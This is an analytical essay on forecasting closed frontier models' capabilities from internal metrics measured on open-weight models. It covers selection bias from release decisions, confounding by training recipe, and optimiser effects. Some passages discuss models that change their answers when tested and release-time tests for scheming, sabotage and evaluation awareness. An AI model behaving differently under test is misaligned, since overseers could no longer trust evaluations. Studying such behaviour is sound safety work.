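Developers also concentrate on different abilities. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and notes that most such figures come from vendors. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in preliminary cyber evaluations. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and care relatively less about benchmark scores. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated attack because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

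The most likely reason for the longer lag on private benchmarks is that developers of open models trained them on public test questions or tuned them to do well on those questions. If so, a forecaster who uses public scores as the measure of capability will overrate the open models in the pool. But some of the difference may be an artefact. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have inflated its own models' scores.

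These estimates can compare open models only with closed models that outsiders have tested. Epoch AI says its own figure may therefore understate the gap, because leading developers do not always release their most capable models. For example, its data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score. If open models trail public products only slightly, they may be adequate for forecasting next month's commercial releases. Forecasts about the systems that developers use internally have to extrapolate further, and outsiders don't know how much further.

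### Compute and documentation

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two prominent Chinese developers of open models, combined, according to Epoch AI. The difference is smaller for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5. The models in published pools used far less compute. Qwen 2.5 7B took about 8.2 × 10²³ operations, one-eightieth of the GPT-5 figure, and Llama 3.2 1B, which had the highest probe AUROC in Manek's sample, took a thousandth.

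Two models can have similar scores after very different training, so a forecaster cannot infer from equal scores that they were trained in similar ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 on the ECI with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, while the closed Grok 4 scores 147.4 with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶, about 120 times as many. Some of this difference reflects inefficiency at Grok's developer, xAI, and some reflects distillation from stronger models.

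Smaller budgets may also affect design. Epoch AI argues that developers short of compute have more reason to gamble on unusual architectures, because their failed training runs cost much less than a frontier developer's. Kimi K3 may be an example. It uses KDA, Moonshot AI's own variant of attention, in 69 of its 93 layers. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. A metric that depends on the layer could behave differently in such a network. Outsiders cannot tell whether KDA makes Kimi K3 more or less like closed models, because they do not know how closed models are designed.

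Documentation doesn't fill the gap, because developers rarely publish the data recipe of a prominent open model. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, is typical. Its weights are free to download, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai has not disclosed its training data or the methods specific to it. Researchers can read an open model's size and architecture from its weights. They usually have neither for closed models, and many of Epoch AI's compute estimates are marked as speculative or missing. There is good evidence that the two groups differ systematically in size, compute and test scores. It is plausible that they also differ systematically in training data, but almost nobody can check.

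### Overlap

Statisticians use the term overlap for the condition that a sample includes cases like those in the target population. If x stands for all the features of a model that affect the relation between metric and capability, the condition is

P(in the pool | x) > 0 for every x that occurs among the targets

A forecaster can compare a closed model with similar open ones only if the two pools overlap. Otherwise, the forecast depends on the shape of the curve the forecaster assumes. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.70 at 1 billion parameters and 0.80 at 10 billion. A straight line against the logarithm of size and a power law for the error (1 − AUROC) both fit these points. Between the two sizes, the curves differ by at most about 0.005, which is too little to detect with any realistic sample of prompts. But at a trillion parameters, the line predicts an AUROC of 1.00, while the power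 law predicts 0.91.

Matching a closed model on one feature is not enough to make an open-weight model comparable to it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same test score as a closed model from three months earlier, but it may differ in size, data and training. The blogger thezvi guesses in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 is about six months behind the frontier, with a smaller gap in post-training and a larger one in pre-training. If that is right, a test score averages over the two gaps, while an internal metric might depend mostly on one of them.

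### A property that small models lose

Extrapolation can fail without any warning in the data, as Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* illustrates. Xu examined seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden vector into token scores, responds strongly to some directions and weakly to others. Xu's metric, Subspace PGA, tests whether the distances between hidden vectors at a given layer align more with the directions to which the matrix responds strongly than with random sets of the same number of directions. At each model's best layer, the alignment exceeded the random baseline by 9 to 24 standard deviations.

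During training, however, models with hidden vectors of 1,024 entries or fewer (up to 410 million parameters in Pythia) gradually lost the alignment in their late layers, while models with 2,048 entries or more (1 billion parameters and up) kept it throughout. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that drifted out of alignment with the matrix and masked the alignment of the rest. Removing those directions restored the alignment.

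A researcher with only the three smallest Pythia models would have concluded that long training erodes this property, and would have been wrong about all four larger ones. Adding more small models would have made the mistake look better supported. The usual alternative measures would not have helped either. The small models' loss kept improving, and Xu found that neither loss curves nor spectral metrics such as effective rank captured the difference.

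The cause may be the amount of training per parameter rather than model size. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest saw over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 6.9-billion-parameter model about 43. The break falls between the 410-million-parameter model, at 730 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model, at 300. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that recent open-weight models used 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 recommend, which works out at roughly 400 tokens per parameter. If training per parameter is the cause, a large modern model could lose the property too, and a forecast based on size would not predict the loss.

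Xu has also rewritten the paper. The November 2026 version has a new title and a different argument, and its main text no longer includes the claim about scale. The earlier result is therefore better used to illustrate how extrapolation can fail than cited as an established fact about Pythia.

A relation between two quantities can also show up only in larger models. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) studied how the curvature of a model's internal geometry relates to how well its activations predict human brain activity during reading. Within a given stage of training, higher curvature went with worse prediction, but this was consistent only in larger models such as Pythia-1B. The paper attributes this to larger models having a clearer signal above the noise of training. If so, the relation may also exist in small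 models, and a researcher who studied only those could wrongly conclude that it is absent.

### If researchers measured the largest open models

Some internal properties hold across a wide range of models. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested ten open-weight models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu altered each model's final hidden vector along the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. In all ten models, this changed the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) came closer to an actual forecast. It fitted a relation between prediction error and semantic agreement with humans on six sizes of Pythia, then applied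 it without refitting to five OLMo checkpoints and five other models, and concluded that models share much of this geometry. Such results make extrapolation more reasonable for the particular properties tested, although Xu tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

A more direct way to address the overlap problem is to measure better models. Kimi K3's weights are public, and the best open models trail the closed frontier by three to ten months, which puts them far closer to it than the models in most published pools. Measuring an internal metric requires running the model, but not training it. Stored at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on three servers of the kind described above, though this compression alters the activations somewhat. That is expensive for a university group but well within the means of a government institute or a company. AISI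 already has a team whose safety research depends partly on access to weights.

A forecaster could fit a curve on models of up to 70 billion parameters, then check its predictions on Kimi K3 and on Amazon Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model. Accurate predictions would be decent evidence that the curve extends to the size and capability of recent closed models. A failure would be harder to interpret. The few open models near the frontier come from different developers, so the forecaster could not tell whether the curve had failed because of the models' size or how they were trained.

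## When an unrepresentative sample distorts a fitted relation

A sample can differ from its target and still give the right curve, depending on why some cases are missing. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, give the example of a study of how a training programme affects earnings, in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. The estimates are biased, and recruiting more participants does not help, because the new ones report just as selectively. In a forecast from model internals, the metric m corresponds to the programme, capability y to earnings, and a developer's release of the weights to reporting.

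Let S be 1 if a model's weights are public and 0 if they are not. A forecaster wants P(y | m), the distribution of capability among all models with a given metric value, but can observe only P(y | m, S = 1). Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a forecaster can recover P(y | m) from the public models alone if and only if y and S are independent given m. This means that among models with the same metric value, developers must be just as likely to release the more capable ones as the less capable ones.

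For example, suppose that half of all models with a probe AUROC of 0.80 can do some task, and that developers release 20 per cent of those that can and 80 per cent of those that can't. Then only 20 per cent of the released models with that AUROC can do it. The share would be the same if only 20 per cent of all such models could do the task and developers ignored the ability when deciding what to release. A forecaster who saw only released models could not tell which was true, even with ten thousand of them.

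### Release that depends on the metric

An invented population of models makes the cases easy to compare. Let

y = m + e

where m and e are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1). The term e stands for everything about capability that the metric misses. The true slope of y on m is 1, so a model with m = 2 has a capability of 2 on average.

Suppose developers release weights only when m is below average. At every value of m in the pool, e still averages 0, so the fitted line keeps its slope of 1. If the relation stays straight above m = 0, where the pool has no models, the line correctly predicts a capability of 2 at m = 2. The correlation between m and y falls from 0.71 to 0.52 because the pool covers a narrower range of m. A weak correlation among open models therefore doesn't by itself mean that the slope is wrong.

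Hardware limits on model size work in much the same way. When researchers predict the metric from model size, leaving out models too large for their GPUs selects on the input, so it does not distort the fitted curve over the sizes they measured. Leaving Qwen out of the evaluation-awareness law was more serious because it selected on the metric, which is the outcome in that curve.

### Release that depends on capability

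Now suppose that developers release weights only when y is below its average of 0. The best-fitting slope among the released models is the covariance of m and y divided by the variance of m, both computed over those models.

1. Capability is the sum of two independent terms with a variance of 1 each, so its variance is 2. Cutting a normal distribution at its average and keeping one half multiplies the variance by 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, by a standard formula in the textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables*. The variance of y in the pool is therefore 2 × 0.363 = 0.727.

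2. Because m and e contribute equally to y, models with a given y have an average m of y/2. So m = y/2 + u, where u has a variance of 1/2 and is independent of y. Release depends only on y and does not change the distribution of u.

3. The covariance of m and y in the pool is half the variance of y, 0.363.

4. The variance of m in the pool is a quarter of the variance of y plus the variance of u: 0.182 + 0.5 = 0.682.

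5. The slope is 0.363 / 0.682 = 0.53.

The released models average −1.13 on y and −0.56 on m, and the fitted line is y = −0.83 + 0.53m. The line is too flat because a model with a high m enters the pool only if its e is low enough to bring its capability below average, so the high-m models in the pool are all less capable than expected from their m.

For an unreleased model with m = 2, the line predicts a capability of 0.24, but unreleased models with that metric value average 2.06. That average lies above the usual 95 per cent prediction interval, which is based on the scatter of the released models around the line and runs from about −1.2 to 1.7. The forecast is also too low at m = 0, where it is −0.83 and unreleased models average 0.80. For early warning of a dangerous ability, underestimating capability is worse than overestimating it.

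Fitting a curve instead of a line could make the forecaster more confident in the mistake. Among released models, average capability rises by 0.89 per unit of m around m = −2, but by only 0.11 around m = 2. Capability therefore appears to level off, although in the full population it rises at the same rate at both points.

The size of the distortion depends on how much developers hold back and how closely the metric tracks capability. If R² is the share of the variation in capability that the metric explains, and k is the share of that variation that selective release removes, then a true slope of 1 becomes

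slope in pool = (1 − k) / (1 − R²k)

In the worked example, R² is 0.5 and k is 0.637. The table gives the slope for other cases, assuming developers always hold back the most capable models.

| Share of models released | Metric explains 90% of capability | Metric explains 50% | Metric explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

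If an internal metric tracked capability very closely, a forecaster could ignore mild selection on capability, because it would be almost the same as selecting on the metric. The internal metrics in use probably don't track capability that closely. In Manek's sample of 11 models, for instance, peak AUROC had almost no correlation with how well the models identified tests when asked.

If the capability is binary and release depends only on whether a model has it, the pool of released models still gives the right odds ratio, as Bareinboim and colleagues note. Suppose that 80 per cent of models with an AUROC of 0.90 have the capability, odds of 4 to 1, compared with 50 per cent at 0.70, odds of 1 to 1. Developers release every model without the capability and a quarter of those with it. In the pool, the odds become 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Both are wrong, but the first is still four times the second.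 The forecaster can therefore learn how fast the odds rise with the metric, but not how common the capability is. The same sample can thus be biased for one measure of association and unbiased for another. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) identifies this as a weakness of definitions of selection bias based on a change in the association.

### Release that depends on two causes

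Epidemiologists instead define selection bias by its causes. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) limits the term to errors that come from restricting a study to cases that share a common effect of two factors, one related to the exposure and the other to the outcome. It uses "confounding" for errors that come from a common cause, as when a training recipe affects both the metric and the capability.

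In one of their examples, a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the general population. A study of heart patients alone would find the two related. A patient without the variant is more likely to be a smoker than one with it, since something else must have caused the disease. The physician Joseph Berkson described the same effect in 1946 for pairs of diseases among hospital patients.

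Release can create a false association in the same way. Imagine 400 models, half strong and half weak. Half of each group come from companies whose strategy is to give models away. All the companies release their weak models, but only those with this strategy release their strong ones. The companies with this strategy also share a training habit that gives their models a high metric value without affecting capability. Across all 400 models, the metric does not predict capability, because half the models with a high value are strong and so are half of those with a low value.

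The pool has 300 open-weight models. Of the 200 with a high metric value, 100 are strong, and none of the 100 with a low value are. In this pool, the metric looks like a good predictor. The 100 closed models outside the pool all have low values, so a forecaster would expect none of them to be strong, but all of them are.

Real cases would be less extreme, but they can also be harder to anticipate. When developers hold back their most capable models, the forecaster knows that the forecast is likely to be too low. But with two causes, the false association can be positive or negative, depending on how each cause affects release and the metric.

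### The transport condition

Open and closed models can also be treated as two separate populations, the pool and the target, that developers built in different ways. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, set out when a relation found in one population holds in another. The simplest case is that it is the same in both, which for a scale means

P(y | m, pool) = P(y | m, target)

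For any given metric value, capability must have the same distribution in open and closed models. Closed models can have high values more often without violating this condition.

If the relation is different, a forecaster can still adjust it when the difference comes entirely from some feature z that is measurable in both groups:

P(y | m, target) = Σ over z of P(y | m, z, pool) · P(z | m, target)

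Suppose that z is whether a model uses a mixture-of-experts design, and that among open models with an AUROC of 0.80, 20 per cent of ordinary models and 50 per cent of mixture-of-experts models change their answers under test. If a tenth of these open models use the design, 23 per cent of them change their answers overall. If nine-tenths of closed models with the same AUROC use it, the correct figure for closed models is 47 per cent. The forecaster can calculate this by reweighting the two open-model rates to match the closed models' mix of designs, provided that those rates also hold for closed models.

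Choosing z requires knowledge of causes. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. If age changes how people respond to the treatment, doctors should reweight the results by age. Suppose instead that the only measured difference is in language skills, which improve with age. If New Yorkers score higher because they are older, the results need adjusting. But if the ages are the same and New Yorkers just learn these skills sooner, the results apply as they stand, and adjusting for language would introduce an error.

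Parameter count could mislead a forecaster in the same way. Models in the pool with more parameters usually had more training compute. If a closed model had more parameters only because its design was sparser, adjusting for its size would amount to assuming more training compute than it had.

Bareinboim and Pearl conclude in a footnote to *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (2016) that applying results from one population to another cannot be justified without knowing what the two have in common and where they differ. More measurements on open models do not supply that knowledge. It has to come from information about how developers build closed models, and developers keep most of that information secret.

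### Reweighting and selection correction

Reweighting makes each observed case stand in for similar cases that are missing. Hernán and colleagues describe a study that starts with four untreated women of similar age and health and loses contact with three. The woman who remains had a one-in-four chance of staying, so she gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 and represents all four. Similarly, if developers released one in four models of a certain size, age and training budget, a forecaster could count each released model four times in the fit.

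The method assumes that the missing models do not differ from the released ones in any unrecorded way that also affects capability, and it fails if they do. Hernán and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption. They calculate the weights from the exposure and the other features. Here the exposure is the metric, which outsiders cannot measure on closed models. A forecaster could leave the metric out of the weights by assuming that release is unrelated to it once the other features are known. But weighting cannot help where the chance of release is zero. In the truncation example, developers release no model with above-average capability, so the pool contains no such models to weight more heavily.

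James Heckman, an economist, developed a different correction for studies of women's work and wages, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), Heckman treats selection as a missing variable in the regression. For open-weight models, the corrected equation would be

E(y | m, released) = a + bm + cλ

where λ comes from a separate estimate of how likely the developer was to release each model. It is 0.20 for a model with a 90 per cent chance of release, 0.80 at 50 per cent and 1.76 at 10 per cent. Its coefficient c is negative if developers tend to hold back models that are more capable than their metric values suggest. Including λ removes the bias from b, if the unexplained parts of capability and of the release decision follow a joint normal distribution.

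To estimate the chance of release, the forecaster needs data on closed models as well as open ones. If release depends on capability, and capability depends on m, those data must include m. The forecaster also needs a factor that affects release but not capability. In a wage study, the number of children might be such a factor, if it affects whether a woman takes a job but not what employers would pay her. Without one, λ is little more than a curved function of m, and the forecaster can hardly distinguish selection from ordinary curvature in the relation between m and capability.

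One way to correct for this bias is to find a factor that affects whether a model is released but not how capable it is. Company strategy is the obvious candidate, but companies that release their models also tend to have less compute, which affects capability. A sudden policy change within one company would be better, especially if its training methods stayed the same. Delayed releases might also help. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests that a model held back today may become safe to release as outside defences improve. Researchers could then measure the same model that had been closed.

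Strong assumptions can sometimes replace missing data. *Limited Dependent Variables* discusses a 1987 newspaper report that American households with incomes of at least $100,000, the top 2 per cent, made $142,000 on average. If the logarithm of income has a normal distribution, these figures imply an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. Similarly, a forecaster who knew the exact release threshold and the distribution of e could recover the true slope of 1 from released models alone. But while economists know roughly how incomes are distributed, nobody knows the distribution of e for language models, and a pool of ten or even forty models is too small to reveal it.

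Outsiders have test scores for closed models. In the truncation example, release did not disturb the relation m = y/2 + u, so a forecaster could fit the line backwards, predicting the metric from capability, and get the correct slope of 0.5 from the pool. The forecaster could then use test scores from open and closed models together to calculate the variance of y, which is 2. The variance of m across all models is then 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and the slope of y on m is 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1, which is correct. This method does not require access to any closed model's activations.

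This correction works only if release depends on capability alone, so that open and closed models of equal capability have the same metric value on average. Differences in training recipe could easily violate that condition. The correction also requires trustworthy test scores, so it would be least useful for behaviour that models change when tested. However, it requires less than the other two corrections, and forecasters could try it now.

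### Bounds

If no correction is credible, the forecaster can state how wrong the scale might be. The assumption is that, at any metric value, average capability in the target is within some amount δ of the pool's curve f:

f(m) − δ ≤ E(y | m, target) ≤ f(m) + δ

In the earlier invented example, a straight line predicts that a model with an AUROC of 0.90 will change its answers under test in 30 per cent of cases. The forecast is 25 to 35 per cent if δ is 5 percentage points, and 15 to 45 per cent if δ is 15 points. Ordinary sampling error widens the interval further.

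If the forecaster has to estimate the closed model's AUROC from its size, that estimate needs a margin too. An error of 0.05 in AUROC changes this forecast by 5 points. Adding a δ of 5 points makes the total margin 10 points, for a range of 20 to 40 per cent.

A forecaster can use the pool to estimate a minimum for δ by leaving out one model family at a time, predicting it from the others, and taking the largest miss. The true error may be much larger. In the truncation example, the line was 1.8 too low for unreleased models at m = 2, and no comparison among released models would have revealed that. A constant δ may also be too small for targets far outside the pool, because the prediction error caused by a wrong slope grows with distance.

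Working backwards from a decision can be more useful. If a company would add safeguards whenever a model changed its answers in more than 20 per cent of cases, a forecast of 30 per cent supports adding them unless the scale makes the forecast at least 10 points too high. Critics and defenders of the scale can then argue about whether an error that large is plausible. Where developers are known to hold back their most capable models, the interval should extend further above the forecast than below it.

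### How developers decide

Developers have no obvious reason to consult a probe's AUROC or a matrix's effective rank before releasing a model, so release rarely depends directly on the metric. There is better evidence that it depends on capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before release to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company classes as high risk in those fields. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

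Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, went through a similar process for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, neither of which it considers among the most capable at the frontier. It mainly asked whether they would add materially to the risk from existing open models. Under this rule, the threshold rises whenever someone else releases a stronger open model, so pools from different years have different cut-offs.

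The company also had the evaluation group Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness, and it based its release decision partly on outside tests of this kind. If developers hold back models that do badly on these tests, a scale for evaluation awareness will be truncated in the way described above.

Other companies release their best models. Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights within days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that this could make commercial sense, since other organisations could then run the model on their own hardware. Selection on capability within the company would do little to bias a curve fitted only to Moonshot's models.

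That does not make the pool representative, because strategy also varies between companies and countries. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine came from Chinese companies, and the tenth was gpt-oss. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. So even if every company with an open strategy released its best model, the pool would still lack the top of the capability range. This pattern may be shifting. Mozilla also reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Raschka reports that Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

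The evidence therefore fits a mixture of selection on capability within some companies and selection on strategy between companies. Forecasters could look for selection on capability by fitting separate curves for companies that release their best models and companies that keep them closed. If truncation is occurring, open models from companies that keep their best models closed should be less capable than the other group's at the same metric value, and the gap should widen towards the top of the range. Differences in training could produce a similar gap, so the most convincing comparison would be within a company that changed its release policy but not its training methods.

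## Training recipe as a common cause of metric and capability

The corrections for selection all deal with models missing from the pool, but a scale can be misleading even when no model is missing. If the training recipe affects both an internal metric and capability, the relation between the two depends on which recipes are in the pool. This confounding is the main reason to think that closed models might follow a different curve from open ones. Researchers can study it experimentally by training small models that differ in one recipe choice at a time.

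A metric can predict a capability without causing it. A barometer predicts storms because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. An internal metric could work the same way if every training recipe that raised it by a given amount also raised capability by a predictable amount. If recipes change the two in different proportions, or in opposite directions, a forecaster has to know which recipe produced the target model.

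### A reversal with no missing models

Suppose only six models exist, three trained with recipe A and three with recipe B. The numbers are invented, and m is the internal metric and y is a benchmark score.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | m = 0.2, y = 50 | m = 0.3, y = 55 | m = 0.4, y = 60 |
| Recipe B | m = 0.5, y = 30 | m = 0.6, y = 35 | m = 0.7, y = 40 |

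Within each recipe, the score rises by 5 points for every 0.1 on the metric, a slope of +50. But a line fitted to all six models has a slope of −40, because recipe B produces higher metric values and lower scores. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

The pooled slope is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w × (slope within recipes) + (1 − w) × (slope between recipe averages)

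where w is the share of the variation in m that lies within recipes. The recipe averages are (0.3, 55) and (0.6, 35), so the slope between them is about −67. Only 23 per cent of the variation in m is within recipes, which gives 0.23 × 50 + 0.77 × (−67), or about −40. The more the recipes differ in their typical metric values, the more the pooled line describes recipes and the less it describes what happens as a model improves.

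For a new model with m = 0.8, recipe A's line predicts a score of 80, recipe B's predicts 45, and the pooled line predicts 31, lower than either. The pooled line would be a reasonable summary if future models used the same two recipes in the same proportions over the same range of m, but a closed model probably uses a third recipe. Even if that recipe's slope is also 50, the forecaster needs to know its score at m = 0, which is 40 for recipe A and 5 for recipe B.

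### Batch size, weight decay and effective rank

The 108 models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained provide the most direct test of whether this happens with a real metric. The researchers measured the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix as a percentage of its maximum, which in these models is the number of dimensions in a hidden vector. At 100 per cent, the matrix uses all its directions equally.

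The models followed the design of Ai2's OLMo family and came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. All had six layers and learned from the Pile, a public text collection. At each size, Kulkarni and colleagues started from one baseline and varied five things:

- batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, from 32 to 512
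- weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, from 0.01 to 0.5
- learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, from a tenth of the recommended value to ten times it
- the final learning rate, at 0, 1 or 10 per cent of its peak
- the amount of training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens

That makes 18 runs per size but 14 distinct recipes, because all five series include the baseline. The main measure of performance was loss on text from the Pile, where lower is better.

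| Change in recipe | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Improves, then gets worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worse in the smallest models, better in larger ones up to a point |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, in a direction that depends on model size |
| Final learning rate of 10 per cent of peak | Rises | Gets worse |
| More training text | Rises | Improves |

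The last two columns match only for the amount of training text, so effective rank is not a reliable guide to performance. Even that match is confounded by batch size. To avoid very long training runs, Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for larger amounts of text, from 32 sequences at 8 billion tokens to 512 at 128 billion. Larger batches raise effective rank by themselves, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the rise came from the extra text.

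They suggest that the batch-size effect arises because common words dominate the update in a small batch and repeatedly push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. A large batch averages over more text, which preserves the spread of the rows. But very large batches can average away fine detail that the model needs, so the matrix keeps a high rank without becoming more useful.

Models with nearly equal loss could have very different effective ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. Many models with high rank and poor performance were trained on little text with large batches.

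Across all 108 models, the rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, so models with higher effective rank generally had lower loss. Controlling for all the training settings weakened the correlation to −0.13, which was not statistically significant. (Another table in the same paper gives −0.26 for what seems to be the same quantity.) Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and tokens did not improve the prediction.

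The same formula applied to the models' final hidden vectors gave a raw correlation of +0.77, so a higher rank went with worse performance. Controlling for the training settings also brought this correlation close to zero, at −0.12. A forecaster who saw only the raw correlations would have had two strong predictors based on the same idea, one for each end of the model's last step, with opposite signs.

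A model's training settings determine its effective rank, apart from random variation between runs. Controlling for all of them therefore removes most of the variation in rank, including any part through which the settings might have affected performance. The small adjusted correlation shows that effective rank adds little predictive information for someone who already knows the recipe, but it does not prove that rank has no effect on performance. Kulkarni and colleagues call their results observational and recommend experiments that change the rank directly while holding everything else constant.

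Effective rank was somewhat informative about how well models performed after compression. When Kulkarni and colleagues stored the finished models' weights at lower precision, the models with very low effective rank deteriorated most. Some models with 4 million parameters and weak weight decay performed well before compression and badly after it. A metric can therefore be useless for one capability and informative about another, so evidence against one scale does not automatically count against others that use the same metric.

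Even the largest of these models is tiny, with about a hundredth as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter models in many published pools. Kimi K3 is about 37,000 times larger. The results give some reason to expect a different pattern at larger sizes. Batch size affected effective rank much less in the larger models. When Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the adjusted correlation separately for each size, it was about zero at 4 and 8 million parameters but −0.48 at 75 million, the only statistically significant value. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they had 18 models per size and four or five settings to control for. But effective rank could become a better predictor as models grow.

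Some recipe choices affect effective rank much more than others. In additional runs, switching from the Pile to another text collection changed effective rank by at most 1.5 percentage points, and moving the normalisation layers had a similarly small effect, but using one matrix for both input and output embeddings raised effective rank by 3 to 7.5 points. A critic of a particular scale therefore has to show that open and closed recipes differ in choices that affect the scale's metric.

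### A claim that rested on Pythia

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, a problem known as saturation. Earlier studies attributed this to a collapse in the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, but almost all the evidence came from Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that each layer ran its attention and feed-forward steps in sequence rather than in parallel, as in Pythia.

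Pythia-14M's loss got worse late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo-style model showed neither change. Kulkarni and colleagues then trained another version on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. Its effective rank fell far below the first version's, but its loss did not get worse.

Low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation, and the experiment doesn't establish what does. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel design, but also note that Pythia's matrix had a much larger top singular value and that its rank fell abruptly, while the OLMo-style model's fell gradually. More importantly for forecasting, comparing Pythia's many sizes and checkpoints could not have exposed the mistake, because they all shared the feature that may have caused both the falling rank and the rising loss.

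### Changing the optimiser in larger models

The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and it provides evidence from larger models. Most language models have used AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately. A newer optimiser, Muon, works on whole matrices. It keeps a running average of the recent gradients for a weight matrix, B, and factors it as B = USVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ hold directions and S holds their sizes. It then discards S and updates the weights W by

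W ← W − ηUVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. If the gradients are 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon still moves the weights equally far in both. One would expect this to produce matrices with more even singular values, and so a higher effective rank.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon produced flatter spectra than Adam in a 160-million-parameter model. Muon also reduced the validation loss after 10,000 steps from Adam's 3.92 to 3.57. Applying Muon only to the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens attention combines, barely helped, with a loss of 3.89. Applying it to the other attention matrices and the feed-forward layers achieved nearly the full gain, with a loss of 3.59. The link between a flatter spectrum and better performance may therefore depend on which matrices a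 researcher measures.

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) made the same comparison with a mixture-of-experts model of 16 billion parameters, over 200 times larger than the largest model of Kulkarni and colleagues. The paper trained one copy with Muon and one with AdamW on the same 1.2 trillion tokens. It measured how evenly each weight matrix uses its directions with an entropy much like the one inside effective rank, but calculated from squared singular values. This entropy was higher under Muon in more than 90 per cent of the weight matrices, and the Muon model scored higher on 10 of 11 benchmarks.

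The gain varied widely between benchmarks. On HumanEval, a programming test, the Muon model scored 37.2 and the AdamW model 29.3. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 60.4 and 60.2, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks the Muon model was 2.1 points worse. If a pool contained both kinds of model, the entropy would look like a good predictor of programming ability and a poor predictor of general knowledge, largely because of the choice of optimiser. These results come from a single pair of training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

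The direction of the association can also change. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon kept the weight matrices of a small language model from collapsing onto a few directions and improved its loss. In a small image-recognition model, AdamW caused no collapse and performed better than Muon. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) came closer to the direct test that Kulkarni and colleagues recommend, by applying Muon's rule only to singular values above or below a threshold. It concludes that keeping the spectrum flat "is not what drives the loss", since AdamW lets the rank collapse and still performs well.

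That conclusion may not hold for every internal metric. When Li and colleagues added a term to GPT-2's training that pushed its hidden vectors apart, perplexity improved slightly, which suggests that representation dispersion has some causal effect on perplexity. A metric with a causal effect is more likely to keep its relation to capability under a new recipe, although other effects of the recipe could still change that relation.

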